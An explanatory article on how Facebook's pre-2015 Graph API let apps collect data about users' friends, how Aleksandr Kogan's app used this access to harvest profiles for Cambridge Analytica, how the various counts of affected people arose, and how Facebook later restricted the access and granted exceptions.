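# Facebook's friend-data permissions and the Cambridge Analytica harvest

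## How Facebook apps could collect data about users' friends

Until 2015, a person who installed an app on Facebook could give the app's developer information about friends who had never used it. In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used this access to collect tens of millions of profiles for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The permissions became widely known in the spring of 2018, when the harvest became a scandal. Kozlowska (2018), in *Facebook and Data Privacy in the Age of Cambridge Analytica*, wrote that the data had been used to help conservative candidates in the 2016 US elections, including Donald Trump. Harbath, a former Facebook employee, traces the firm's methods in *History of the Cambridge Analytica Controversy* to tools that Facebook released to developers in 2010.

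Apps collected this data mainly through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that an outside program can use to get data from a service. Facebook had run a "Platform" for outside developers since 2007. Developers could build games and quizzes that ran inside the site, or let people log in to the developers' websites with a Facebook account. In return for making Facebook more useful, they got access to its enormous audience and to some of its data about those users. Data about friends had ordinary uses. For example, a travel app could show which friends had been to a city, and a horoscope app could look up their birthdays.

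On April 21, 2010, Facebook launched the first version of its Graph API (Graph API v1). The "graph" is Facebook's map of people, photos, pages and events, and of the connections between them, such as friendships and likes.

### From the permission screen to a friend's profile

Facebook had previously given apps even more data. In a post to a privacy mailing list, Caceres (2010), who worked at the browser maker Opera, quoted Facebook's developer guide, according to which an installed app had until then automatically received everything that the installing user could read on the site. From June 30, 2010, an app would by default get only public information and basics such as friends' names and pictures, and would have to request the rest. The friend permissions that later became notorious therefore began as a restriction. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook hands more control over outside applications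 to users* (2010) linked the change to complaints from privacy officials in Canada. Caceres welcomed the change but thought that it "still dumps the responsibility on the user".

Under the new system, a developer first sent the user to a permission screen. The screen's web address included the app's ID, a return address and a list called "scope", which named the permissions the developer wanted. Facebook (2011) gave developers an example that asked for the user's street address and mobile number. Many permissions came in pairs, one for the user's data and one for their friends' data, such as user_photos and friends_photos, or user_likes and friends_likes.

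The user then saw all the requests together on one screen. Beard (2010), Facebook's head of developer relations, presented this screen in *A New Data Model* as a way to give people "transparency and control". But users could not choose which items to grant, as Ortutay (2010) reported for the Associated Press in *Facebook launches 'permissions' for apps, websites*. Someone who did not want to give a quiz app their friends' likes, when it requested them, could not use the app.

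If the user accepted, the app received a short code. In a sample program that Facebook published for developers, the app's server exchanges this code, along with the app's ID and a secret key, for an access token. The app attaches this token, a string of characters, to later requests so that it can make them on the user's behalf.

Next came the friends list. An app user handed this over simply by authorising the app, according to Facebook's *Building Simplified Platform Experiences for Users*, a post from 2010. For everything else, Facebook's *Graph API* guide, in a copy archived in December 2012, gives a simple pattern: the ID of a person or thing, followed by the kind of connection wanted. A program collecting friends' likes, birthdays and locations would have worked roughly like this (schematically, with the server's address left out):

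```
Permissions requested on the screen:
  scope=user_likes,friends_likes,friends_birthday,friends_location

Get the app user's list of friends:
  GET /me/friends?access_token=TOKEN

Then, for each friend on the list:
  GET /FRIEND_ID/likes?access_token=TOKEN
  GET /FRIEND_ID?fields=birthday,location&access_token=TOKEN
```

Here "me" is the person who accepted the permissions screen. The first request returns that person's friends and their IDs, and the program puts each ID into the later requests. Developers could also name several people in one request or send many requests in a batch, which made it practical to go through hundreds of friends per app user. None of this took unusual skill. Barbera's *getLikes* documents a ready-made function for the statistics language R that takes a friend's ID and a token with the user_likes and friends_likes permissions, and returns up to 500 of that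 friend's likes by default.

Facebook needed only the app user's permission to send a friend's data to the app's developer. The friend did not have to do anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, later used the term "affected friends" for people whose data went to a developer because a friend used the app, although they had not installed it themselves.

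In April 2010, Facebook also lifted a rule that barred developers from keeping most data for more than 24 hours. The rule had forced large apps to request the same names repeatedly. Beard announced the change on the day the Graph API came out. Developers could now keep copies on their own servers, and those copies would not change if a friend later tightened a setting or deleted a post.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed when the government sought penalties from Facebook, lists thirty kinds of data that developers could collect about affected friends. The main ones fall into a few groups:

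| Group | Data about a friend |
|---|---|
| Background | Birthday, hometown, current city, education, work history |
| Personal life and beliefs | Relationships, relationship details, religious and political views |
| Tastes | Likes, interests, activity involving books, music, news, games and videos |
| Posts and media | Status updates, notes, photos, videos |
| Movements and company | Check-ins, events, groups, whether the person was online |

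Likes may have been among the most revealing of these data. The Department of Justice cited research suggesting that a person's likes can predict their personality traits, sometimes better than their friends and family can.

### What a friend could do about it

In principle, a user's friend could refuse this data collection through either of two settings. Most of the detail about these settings comes from the Department of Justice's complaint, which presents one side of a lawsuit but reproduces Facebook's own screens and wording.

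The narrower setting, "Apps others use", let a person untick categories of information that friends' apps could otherwise collect. By default, Facebook shared every category with developers who asked for it, except "Religious and political views" and "Interested in" (the sex of the people a user wanted to meet). Symeonidis and Biczók (2018) similarly write in *Collateral Damage of Facebook Third-Party Applications* that friends' apps could get almost all profile information unless a person unticked the boxes.

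The broader setting, "Platform", was also on by default. Turning it off stopped friends' apps from getting the person's data, but also prevented the person from using any Facebook apps. Facebook's warning beside the switch was mainly about losing these apps and about friends no longer being able to "interact and share with you using apps and websites". The warning did not explain that the switch also controlled what developers could learn about the person.

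Both settings were on a page for managing apps, separate from the main privacy page. "Apps others use" was at the bottom, below the apps the person had installed. Facebook explained there that people who could see a user's information "can bring it with them when they use apps". Someone who used no apps had little reason to open the page.

People did use the audience setting, which limited a post or a profile item to "Friends", but it did not keep out apps that their friends installed. Suppose that Ana shares her photos with friends only, and her friend Ben installs a game that asks for friends_photos. The game can fetch her photos because Ben is allowed to see them and has granted the permission. Symeonidis, Biczók and colleagues, in *Collateral damage of Facebook third-party applications*, write this rule as a logical "and", in which an app gets an item if the owner's privacy settings open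 it to the friend and the friend accepts the app's request for it. Ana could have kept the photos from the game by hiding them from Ben, but then she would not have been sharing them with all her friends.

The Department of Justice alleged that only "a very low percentage" of users opted out by changing either setting, but it gave no figure. In a survey of 114 people by Symeonidis and colleagues, 81% were very or extremely concerned about apps collecting their data through friends without their approval. About half had changed their privacy settings at some point, and of these only 35% appear to have limited what friends' apps could take. The respondents came from the researchers' own circles and were unusually well educated, so the percentages do not apply to Facebook users in general. But if concerned, well-educated people mostly left the setting alone, its obscurity is a likelier explanation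 than a lack of concern.

### The 2012 Order and the removed warning

Well before Kogan built his app, the FTC had charged Facebook with deceiving users by telling them that they could restrict information to a limited audience, such as "Friends", when that choice did not stop Facebook from passing the information to the developers of friends' apps. Facebook settled, and the resulting order (the "2012 Order") became final in August 2012. It forbade the company to misrepresent how much users could control the privacy of their information, what steps they had to take to do so, and how far Facebook made the information accessible to third parties. It also required a privacy programme, with an outside assessor to report on it every two years.

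These prohibitions concerned what Facebook told people and did not require it to shut off friend permissions. A clear enough warning might have largely satisfied them. Around the time of the settlement, Facebook put a warning at the top of its desktop privacy page, reminding users that the people they shared with "can always share your information with others, including apps".

About four months after the order took effect, Facebook removed the warning. The sharing continued, and the opt-out stayed where it was. Facebook kept a similar warning on the mobile privacy page until about March 2013, then removed both it and the page's link to the app settings. By then the company had introduced "Privacy Shortcuts", a tool meant to bring the key settings together. It again let people limit posts to friends but left out friends' apps. The U.S. Department of Justice later treated this as a repeat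 of the conduct that had led to the order.

### What the rules forbade and what Facebook checked

Because so few friends opted out, their protection depended largely on what developers chose to do with the data. Facebook's Platform Policies set fairly strict rules for developers. The policies allowed an app to request only the data it needed to run or to improve the user's experience. They also required developers to obtain consent for certain uses and restricted the sale and transfer of data. Developers could not pass any data from Facebook to an advertising network or a data broker, directly or indirectly, even in aggregate or anonymous form.

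Developers agreed to Facebook's rules by ticking a box. According to the Department of Justice, Facebook generally did no other screening of developers or their apps before giving them access. An automated tool tested whether an app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not read the policy to check whether it complied with the rules. It also did not routinely check whether an app that asked for friends' work histories or photos had any use for them.

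This meant Facebook could enforce its rules only after it learned of a violation, when the data had already left its platform. The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook's penalties, and how quickly it imposed them, depended partly on how much money a developer brought in. Facebook also had no organised way of tracking data after it left, and when it began to investigate misuse in 2018, it could not establish where most of the data had ended up. The 2010 rules required apps to let users delete their data, but friends who did not know that an app existed could not ask it to delete theirs.

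### How likely exposure was

The chance that at least one friend will install a given app is easy to underestimate. Say that a person has *n* friends and that each installs the app with probability *p*, independently of the others. One friend stays away with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of exposure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one person in a thousand installs an app (*p* = 0.001), someone with 300 friends has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of having at least one friend who installed it. For someone with 1,000 friends, the chance is about 63%. An app with few users can therefore collect data about a good part of the population if it asks for friend permissions.

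Symeonidis and colleagues applied this formula to real apps, estimating *p* as an app's monthly users divided by Facebook's roughly 1.1 billion. TripAdvisor, the most popular app in their data that collected friends' information, had about 10 million monthly users. They estimated that a person with 200 friends had a more than 78% chance of exposure.

The formula's assumption of independence is a simplification, because friends resemble one another and recommend apps to each other. The researchers tested the effect of dropping this assumption by simulating networks of a million people. When an app spread within tight clusters of friends, each new installation mostly reached people the app had already reached, so the same number of installations exposed fewer people. Exposure was higher in networks where a few members had very many friends and were also more likely to install the app. The formula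 can therefore overestimate or underestimate exposure, and its result is best read as an order of magnitude.

Symeonidis and colleagues used AppInspect, a public dataset of 16,808 Facebook apps from 2012 to 2014 that records the permissions each app requested. They found that 1,202 apps, or 7.15%, could collect data about users' friends. Of the 207 of these apps that had at least 10,000 monthly users, nearly three quarters could collect only one item about a friend, and the rest could collect between two and eleven. Among the 207, 97 could collect friends' photos, the most common item, while 39 could collect their location and 35 their work history.

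So most apps did not use the friend permissions, and most of the popular ones that did requested little data. The figures show what apps could collect if everyone kept the default settings, not what developers actually downloaded. They also cover only a small sample of apps. The Department of Justice put the total at more than 36 million in 2012, although many of those probably had few or no users. According to Facebook reports from 2014 that the department cited, more than 13,000 apps requested affected friends' data every day.

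A developer with several apps could also learn more about a person than any one app collected, because Facebook gave each person the same ID in every app and the developer could use it to combine the data. The 207 apps came from 88 developers, one of which could collect eighteen different items about a person through friends' installations alone.

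## What Kogan's app collected, and where the figure of 87 million comes from

Kogan already had a working Facebook app when Cambridge Analytica's people found him. He ran the Cambridge Prosociality and Well-Being Lab (CPW Lab) in the university's psychology department, and in 2013 he wrote the CPW Lab app, which put a Facebook login button into the lab's studies. He told British MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that an app like this took three or four days to write. He said that the lab's version collected no names and that its data stayed on the lab's servers.

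In early 2014 Kogan met staff of SCL Elections, a British affiliate of Cambridge Analytica. They wanted to profile individual American voters, and researchers at the university's Psychometrics Centre had found that Facebook likes could predict personality. By Kogan's account, SCL first tried to buy a dataset from one of these researchers, David Stillwell, who refused because he had told his participants that their data was for academic work. The next plan was for Kogan to collect new data and run it through the Centre's models. The Centre insisted on $500,000, SCL would not pay, and Kogan and his business partner, Joseph Chancellor, built their own models. Kogan thought the Centre had misjudged its position, telling the MPs that "data is far more valuable than models."

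### The contract and the converted app

Kogan incorporated Global Science Research (GSR) on May 29, 2014, and on June 4 the company signed an agreement with SCL Elections. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's ruling in its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, sets out the terms. GSR would collect profile data on app users and their friends in 11 US states, score each person's personality, match the profiles to voter records that SCL supplied, and send SCL the matched records. GSR kept the original dataset and licensed SCL to use it. SCL was acting for Cambridge Analytica, whose chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed the agreement.

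The FTC never had to prove this account, because Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy and did not answer the complaint. The commission therefore took the alleged facts as established, but Kogan's testimony matches most of them. Christopher Wylie, the firm's research director until the end of 2014 and later a whistleblower, also described the contract to the MPs. He wrote in *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie* that the contract named Facebook as the source and that friends' data was the main selling point.

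Kogan then turned the CPW Lab app into the GSRApp. He changed its name and description, posted commercial terms of service that he said Wylie had given him, and sent the new data to a separate database. Reusing the old registration let the app keep its access to friends' data. Facebook had announced in April that new apps would get no such data, while existing apps would keep their access for another year.

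The app is better known as "thisisyourdigitallife", and the FTC treats both names as referring to the same app. Kogan, however, told MPs that thisisyourdigitallife was a separate app, that only a couple of hundred people ever used it, and that its data never went to SCL.

### What participants were told

GSR paid people to install the app, although many later assumed it had spread as a viral quiz. Some early recruiting took place on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where GSR offered Americans $1 or $2 to complete a survey and install the app, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Failed to Protect 30 Million Users From Having Their Data Harvested*. After a small trial showed that Facebook profiles could be matched to voter records, the project moved to the survey company Qualtrics, which recruited four waves of paid US participants in the summer of 2014. SCL paid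 the bill, which Kogan put at $3 to $4 a person and $600,000 to $800,000 in all. The FTC says only that it exceeded $500,000.

Each wave had its own questions, on subjects such as people's political orientation, how often they voted and their views on controversial issues. SCL and Cambridge Analytica added some of the questions, including several on national security that interested a client.

Every survey also asked for access to the participant's Facebook data. About half refused at first. Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan then added an assurance to the request: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". This was false, because the app took each user's Facebook User ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile. Phillips inferred that the assurance probably changed the decisions of a substantial number of people. Facebook's permission screen came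 next and would have listed the data the app wanted, including friends' data, but participants had just read that they would stay anonymous.

The FTC ruled that the assurance was deceptive. It also ruled against Cambridge Analytica on two counts involving Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States. The firm had still claimed to be a member after its certification lapsed in May 2018, and had not confirmed that it would keep protecting the data it received as a member. Neither count concerned the GSRApp data, which the firm had acquired before it joined.

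### The fields taken

The FTC's *Complaint* lists the data that the app took from people in the United States:

| Data | App users | Affected friends |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook User ID | Yes | Yes |
| Name | Not listed | Yes |
| Gender | Yes | Yes |
| Birthdate | Yes | Yes |
| Current city | Yes | Yes |
| Likes of public pages | Yes | Yes |
| Friends list | Yes | Not listed |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Facebook over what the company had told investors about the affair. The SEC's *Complaint* (2019) says that the app also collected its users' names, and Kogan agreed when an MP suggested that the commercial data, unlike the lab's, included names. If so, the assurance was false even about names.

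This list was short compared with the thirty kinds of friends' data that Facebook offered developers, and it included no photos, posts or work histories. Facebook said that about 1,500 people had also given Kogan access to their private messages, according to Varsity's *Cambridge researcher revealed he had access to ‘very sensitive, private’ Facebook messages*. Kogan told Varsity that none of these messages went to Cambridge Analytica.

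### Scoring people who had answered nothing

The surveys mattered mainly as training data. App users supplied both their answers and their likes. The answers gave each user a score on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kogan and Chancellor then trained a model to predict those scores from likes alone, so they could run it on the likes of friends who had never seen the survey.

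Kogan said that this took only "a few well-understood statistical techniques". In the simplest model of this type, each page gets a weight for each trait, and a person's predicted score is

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

where *x*ⱼ is 1 if the person likes page *j* and 0 if not, *w*ⱼ is that page's weight, and *b* is a constant. Training finds the weights that best reproduce the app users' survey scores. In an example that the FTC took from the Psychometrics Centre's research, the pages that pointed to a conservative, conventional person included those for George W. Bush, hip-hop and the romantic comedy *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*.

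A single like is weak evidence because people like pages for all sorts of reasons. A prediction from one or two likes depends almost entirely on one or two uncertain weights, but with more likes, some of the errors cancel out. Kogan therefore gave each score a confidence level based on the number of likes, and generally wanted at least 10 likes before he trusted a score. The app could collect a friend's profile that had too few likes to produce a usable score.

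The same method worked for the political questions. Kogan said he did not need to know what a question was about, because each answer was just a number to predict.

A campaign could do little with a score until someone matched it to a registered voter. The FTC does not say which fields GSR used for matching, but names, birthdates and cities are the most likely. Matching would also explain why the app collected friends' names, which the model did not need.

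### What Cambridge Analytica received

The first delivery covered the 11 states in the contract and, as Kogan recalled, two or three million people. The app had collected data from the whole country, partly because participants had friends in other states. A participant in Virginia, for example, might bring in data on friends in West Virginia.

In January 2015, GSR and SCL made a second agreement covering the other 39 states, with a more limited set of personality scores. The SEC says the payment was £200,000, while Kogan says it was £230,000. An addendum in April also gave Cambridge Analytica the Facebook data used to train the model, and data on whether people in the second delivery liked any of about 500 pages the firm had picked. GSR made its last transfer in May. By then, according to the SEC, Cambridge Analytica had names, birthdays, genders, locations, personality scores and a selection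 of likes for about 30 million people.

The SEC says that in the autumn of 2014 Kogan also gave an unnamed "Company A" demographic data and *all* page likes for about 30 million US users, more detail about likes than Cambridge Analytica got. Company A was probably Eunoia, a firm Wylie set up after leaving SCL. Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that he had given Eunoia his dataset in exchange for other datasets that never arrived.

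### Five counts of the people affected

Five figures are in common use, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000–270,000 | App users in the United States | FTC, 2019 |
| 50–65 million | Affected friends whose data the app collected | FTC, 2019 |
| At least 30 million | Identifiable US consumers among those friends | FTC, 2019 |
| Over 50 million | Accounts harvested, according to the first reports of the scandal | Press, March 2018 |
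| Up to 87 million | The most accounts that the app could have reached, in all countries | Facebook, April 2018 |

Thirty million is the best-supported count of the people whose data Cambridge Analytica received. The firm said it had licensed data on about 30 million people (McHugh and Luckerson, 2018), and a year earlier a source had given The Intercept the same figure for "usable" profiles. The 10-like rule may partly explain why this figure is so much smaller than the number of friends whose data the app collected.

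Owen (2018) traced the press figure of 50 million to the New York Times, the Guardian and the Observer. Kogan himself had claimed to have a sample of "50+ million individuals" in a talk in Singapore in late 2014.

Facebook published its own figure on April 4, 2018, when Schroepfer (2018) wrote in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* that the information of up to 87 million people "may have been improperly shared" with Cambridge Analytica. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, explained the method that day in a call with reporters, transcribed in Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018). Facebook had no logs showing when the app had requested each user's friends, so it took each app user's friends list at its longest during the period and assumed that Kogan had collected all of it then. The total counts unique accounts, including those of app users, according to a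 Facebook note quoted in GMA News' *PHL had 2nd most number of accounts accessed by Cambridge Analytica*.

So 87 million is the maximum number of people whose data the app could have collected. Zuckerberg was "quite confident" that the true number was no higher and said it could well be lower. He added that Facebook did not know how many people's data Kogan had obtained, or what he had sold to Cambridge Analytica.

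Facebook also listed the ten countries with the most affected accounts. The first four were the United States (70,632,350), the Philippines (1,175,870), Indonesia (1,096,666) and the United Kingdom (1,079,031), according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH 2nd most affected country by Cambridge Analytica data mining scandal*. Mexico, Canada and India came next, with between about 560,000 and 790,000 each, according to Eagle News' *Facebook*. The Jakarta Post's *Over 1m Indonesian users affected in Facebook privacy scandal* (2018) reported a US share of 81.6%, which implies a total of about 86.6 million before rounding. The country figures come from the same assumptions as the total and are also upper limits, though they look exact.

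### Checking the figures against the friends lists

Dividing the number of people reached by the number of app users gives a rough check on these figures:

- 50 million ÷ 270,000 ≈ 185 distinct friends per app user
- 65 million ÷ 250,000 = 260
- 87 million ÷ 270,000 ≈ 322

The true average number of friends must be higher than these ratios, because friend lists overlap. If two app users have 200 friends each and share 50 of them, the app reaches 350 distinct people, or 175 per user. With hundreds of thousands of app users in one country, there would be many overlaps.

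Kogan told the MPs that each participant brought in an average of about 200 to 300 people. For 270,000 app users, that makes 54 to 81 million entries. Removing people who appear on more than one list would lower the total, so Kogan's average is compatible with the FTC's figure of 50 to 65 million friends. Facebook's figure of 87 million is above the top of his range.

Part of the excess presumably comes from counting every friend list at its longest. Another part comes from dividing a worldwide total by a count of American users. Facebook also counted app users in other countries, including 748 in Indonesia, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The institute describes the 1,096,666 affected Indonesians as these users and their friends, but each user would need nearly 1,500 distinct friends to reach that total. Many of those Indonesians were more likely friends of app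 users in other countries. At Zuckerberg's Senate hearing, a senator put the number of app users at about 300,000, according to a transcript in iMore's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg addresses Cambridge Analytica scandal*. That would lower the last ratio to 290.

### The deletion demand and the surviving copies

On December 11, 2015, the Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica was using psychological profiles drawn from tens of millions of Facebook users. A Facebook employee contacted Kogan and the firm the same day, and within days both confirmed that Kogan had given the firm personality scores. The employee concluded that this broke the Platform Policies, told both to delete the scores, and told Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. Cambridge Analytica soon replied that it had deleted the scores.

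Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had both understated how much data he gave the company. In June 2016, Kogan signed a settlement with Facebook and certified that he had deleted the data. He disclosed in the certificate that he had also given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, locations and some likes. Cambridge Analytica did not send a similar certificate until April 2017. Between the two certifications, a Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept that Facebook's investigation had found nothing "that suggests wrongdoing".

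Facebook does not appear to have checked forensically that the data had been deleted, according to Privacy International's *Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of 50 million Facebook profiles*. Kogan doubted that an audit would have caught anyone determined to cheat, since they could keep a copy on a hidden hard drive. In 2018 Facebook arranged a forensic audit of Cambridge Analytica, then suspended it so that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, could investigate first.

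According to TechYes, the British broadcaster Channel 4 reported in March 2018 that copies of data on hundreds of thousands of people were still circulating. The FTC found in 2019 that individuals or other entities still had the GSRApp data, models based on it, or both, but it did not name them or say how much they held.

Deleting the profiles does not delete what a model has learned from them. Wylie claimed that Cambridge Analytica had originally trained all its models, including those for party affiliation and turnout, on the GSR data. The 2019 FTC settlements required Kogan and Nix to destroy the data and any work derived from it.

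## How Facebook ended friend-data access, and who kept it

By August 2013, about a year before Kogan's paid surveys, Facebook had decided to stop apps from collecting data about users' friends. The U.S. Department of Justice later quoted the reasoning from an internal document: "Users should not be able to act as a proxy" for apps seeking information about friends who had shown no interest in those apps.

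The next month, Facebook audited a set of apps to decide whether to revoke their permissions. Over 30 days, the apps had made hundreds of millions of requests for data, including friends' work histories, photos, relationships and birthdays. One app alone made more than 450 million requests, or roughly 33 per monthly active user. An app that looked up each friend separately could easily exceed that rate. But the volume surprised one Facebook employee, who wrote that the company was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

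In October, senior managers noted that misuse of friend permissions was widespread and that developers were making more than 800 billion API requests of all kinds a month. Managers planning the changes in 2014 also had the reports that more than 13,000 apps a day were requesting friends' data. Even so, Facebook kept friend permissions open to new apps for about eight months after the internal decision, and to existing apps for about twenty.

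### The new rules of April 30, 2014

Facebook announced Graph API v2 at F8, its developer conference. Spehar (2014), in *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0*, told developers that people were "often surprised when a friend shares their information with an app". From now on, each person would decide what to share about themselves. The new rules applied to new apps from that day:

| | Graph API v1 | Graph API v2 |
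|---|---|---|
| Data about a friend | App user could grant access | Friend had to log in to the app and grant access |
| Friends list | All the app user's friends | Only friends who also used the app |
| Permission screen | Accept everything or do without the app | User could decline individual items |
| Review by Facebook | Generally none | Needed for anything beyond public profile, email address and friends list |
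| User ID | The same in every app | Different in each app, for people logging in for the first time |

A program like the one in the first section would now fail at its first step. Cerquone, a developer, complained on a programming forum that the usual request for a user's friends no longer returned people who had not used his app. Another user pointed him to Facebook's changelog, where Facebook had written that the list "now only returns friends who also use your app". Without the other friends' IDs, a program could not request their likes or birthdays, and Facebook had also removed the permissions for doing so. Facebook later let apps see how many friends a user had in total, according to its changelog for *Version 2.1* (2014).

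The separate user IDs made it harder for different developers to combine their data about a person. They did less to stop one developer from combining data from its own apps, because Facebook provided a tool for matching a person's IDs across them.

Symeonidis and colleagues found that the new version disclosed more data than Facebook had announced. Using versions 2.0 to 2.3, they could still retrieve up to fourteen items from friends' profiles. They reported this to Facebook but had received no answer by April 2018. Their finding conflicts with the Department of Justice's statement that Graph API v2 did not let developers collect affected friends' data. The finding shows that outsiders could retrieve some of the data, but not whether commercial developers did.

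### The year of grace and Kogan's app

Existing apps had until April 30, 2015 to move to the new version. Until then, they could keep using their friend permissions and any others that Facebook's reviewers had not approved, as Facebook (2015) reminded developers. The delay gave developers time to rebuild apps that would otherwise have stopped working.

Spehar told developers about the extra year in the post, but the Department of Justice alleged that Facebook did not tell its users. In the F8 keynote, Facebook had said that "now, everyone has to choose to share their own data". In September 2014 it launched Privacy Checkup, a tool for reviewing privacy settings. The tool listed the apps a person had installed, but not the friends' apps that could still read the person's profile.

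Kogan's harvest for Cambridge Analytica took place during this year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By August 2013 | Facebook decides internally to end access to friends' data |
| April 30, 2014 | Facebook announces the change and applies it to new apps |
| June 4, 2014 | GSR signs its contract with SCL Elections |
| Summer 2014 | Four waves of paid participants take the surveys |
| January 2015 | GSR and SCL agree to cover the other 39 states |
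| April 30, 2015 | Facebook shuts Graph API v1 to most developers |
| May 2015 | GSR makes its last transfer of data |

GSR signed the contract about ten months after Facebook's internal decision and five weeks after the public announcement. If Kogan had registered a new app that day, Facebook would have denied it access to friends' data, and he would have needed approval to collect even the participants' own likes. He avoided both restrictions by converting his 2013 app.

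Without friends' data, the project could have profiled only the people who installed the app, about 1% of the number whose data Cambridge Analytica received.

### The shutdown and its exceptions

On April 30, 2015, Facebook began moving the remaining apps to Graph API v2. App Developer Magazine's *Upgrade Your App To Facebook Graph API v2.0+ by December 25* had explained in October 2014 that Facebook would treat old requests as v2 requests and remove friend permissions for all of an app's users, including people who had granted them years before. The change could not remove data that developers had already copied to their own servers.

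By then, Facebook had reviewed more than 40,000 apps, according to *What to Expect on April 30* (Cross, 2015). Apps with the new login asked for 50% fewer permissions on average, and the share of people who went on to log in from the login screen was 11 percentage points higher than before. Asking for less data may therefore have helped developers as well as users.

More than two dozen "whitelisted" developers kept their access, according to the Department of Justice, including gaming, retail and technology companies and the makers of dating apps. Between them they could read friends' likes, locations, education, relationship status, religion, photos and other data. Some kept this access for months and others for years. Facebook had given it to a few developers as a test of new features and left it active until June 2018. Facebook did not tell users about any of this.

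Facebook gave a different count in written answers to the US House of Representatives in June 2018. It said it had given 61 developers, including the dating app Hinge and the delivery company UPS, about six more months to comply, according to Fox Business' *Facebook reveals apps, others that got special access to user data*. One developer, the accessibility company Serotek, got eight months, SC Magazine reported. Facebook added that five other companies could in theory have accessed friends' data through a test. These may be the developers whose access lasted until 2018, but the Department of Justice did not explain how its count relates to Facebook's.

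### The arrangements with device makers

Phone makers had another route to friends' data. Before app stores existed, Facebook built special APIs that let manufacturers create their own versions of Facebook for their devices. About 60 companies used them over a decade, including Apple, Amazon, BlackBerry, Microsoft and Samsung.

The New York Times revealed the extent of these arrangements in June 2018, when most were still in effect. Device makers could get data about users' friends without the friends' explicit consent, sometimes even when the friends believed they had blocked all sharing, according to the Times report carried in Gulf News as *Facebook gave device makers deep access to data on users and friends*. Quartz recounted that in the newspaper's test, a 2013 BlackBerry connected to an account with 556 friends could reach data about hundreds of thousands of people, so the access must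 have extended well beyond the account's own friends.

In *Why We Disagree with The New York Times*, Archibong (2018), then Facebook's vice president of product partnerships, defended the arrangements. Contracts allowed device makers to use the data only to recreate Facebook, and Facebook's staff approved the versions they built. He said that a device could show a friend's photos only if the friend had shared them with its user, and that Facebook knew of no abuse.

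These controls were tighter than those ordinary developers faced. But under Graph API v1, sharing a photo with a friend had also, by default, let that friend's apps read it. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a phone maker counts as an outsider or as part of Facebook's own service. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thought the arrangements contradicted Zuckerberg's account of the 2014 change, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

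Facebook announced in April 2018 that it would wind these APIs down, and it had ended 22 partnerships by the time Archibong wrote. Digital Trends reported that Facebook had stopped sharing data with 38 companies by July. The Times then found that special access had extended well beyond phones. According to the summary of the Times report in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook gave more than 150 companies special access to your data* (2018), Microsoft could see the names of virtually all users' friends, and Amazon could get people's contact information through their friends.

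### Was the change about trust or revenue?

Facebook presented the 2014 change as a response to its users, and its own 2013 survey supports this. Respondents worried about sharing data with apps and about the information apps used for marketing, and they thought apps asked for more than they needed. Employees privately discussed the problem in similar terms, and one wrote that requests for data such as work history and relationships were "really bad for user trust".

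Critics argue that Facebook also wanted to make money from the data and keep it from competitors. Much of their evidence comes from a lawsuit by Six4Three, a developer whose app searched for photos of users' friends in bikinis. Six4Three sued in 2015 after losing access to friends' data, and obtained internal Facebook papers that a California court placed under seal. In November 2018, the UK Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) Committee ordered Six4Three's founder, who was visiting London, to hand them over. The committee published about 250 pages of them on December 5.

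The papers show that in 2012 Zuckerberg was considering limits on friends' data as part of a business plan. The DCMS Committee's final report, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (February 2019), quotes an October 2012 email in which he suggested charging developers about $0.10 per user per year to read data, including friends' data. An app with 10 million users would have owed about $1 million a year, which its developer could have covered by buying Facebook ads or using Facebook's payment system.

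Later that month, Zuckerberg wrote that he was coming round to "locking down some parts of platform", including friends' data. He doubted that leaks were a major risk and could not think of a case in which data had passed from one developer to another and "caused a real issue for us". In November he proposed limiting the friend list that a developer received to friends who also used the app. Graph API v2 introduced this limit seventeen months later.

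In the same email, Zuckerberg called for "full reciprocity," meaning that apps that used Facebook's data would have to let people share their activity in the app back to Facebook. He wrote that a useful outside app might be good for the world but was "not good for us" unless people shared back. Facebook adopted a reciprocity rule in 2013. Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) stressed that the rule required developers to offer this option and that people chose whether to use it.

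In September 2013, a Facebook employee preparing a talk wrote that apps would need to spend $250,000 a year on mobile advertising "to maintain access to the data". The Department of Justice described a similar plan, under which Facebook would ask apps above this threshold to confirm that they needed their data and would cut off those below it. The evidence is weaker than the DCMS Committee's conclusion that the link between spending and access was "set in stone" by that autumn. The department alleged only that Facebook considered the threshold, and Facebook says that it kept the platform free and never required developers to buy advertising.

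Facebook's interest in limiting competitors is easier to document. On the day Twitter launched the video app Vine in January 2013, a Facebook executive proposed cutting off Vine's access to users' friends, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." Facebook said its restrictions on apps that copied its main functions were common in the industry, but said in 2018 that it would drop the policy.

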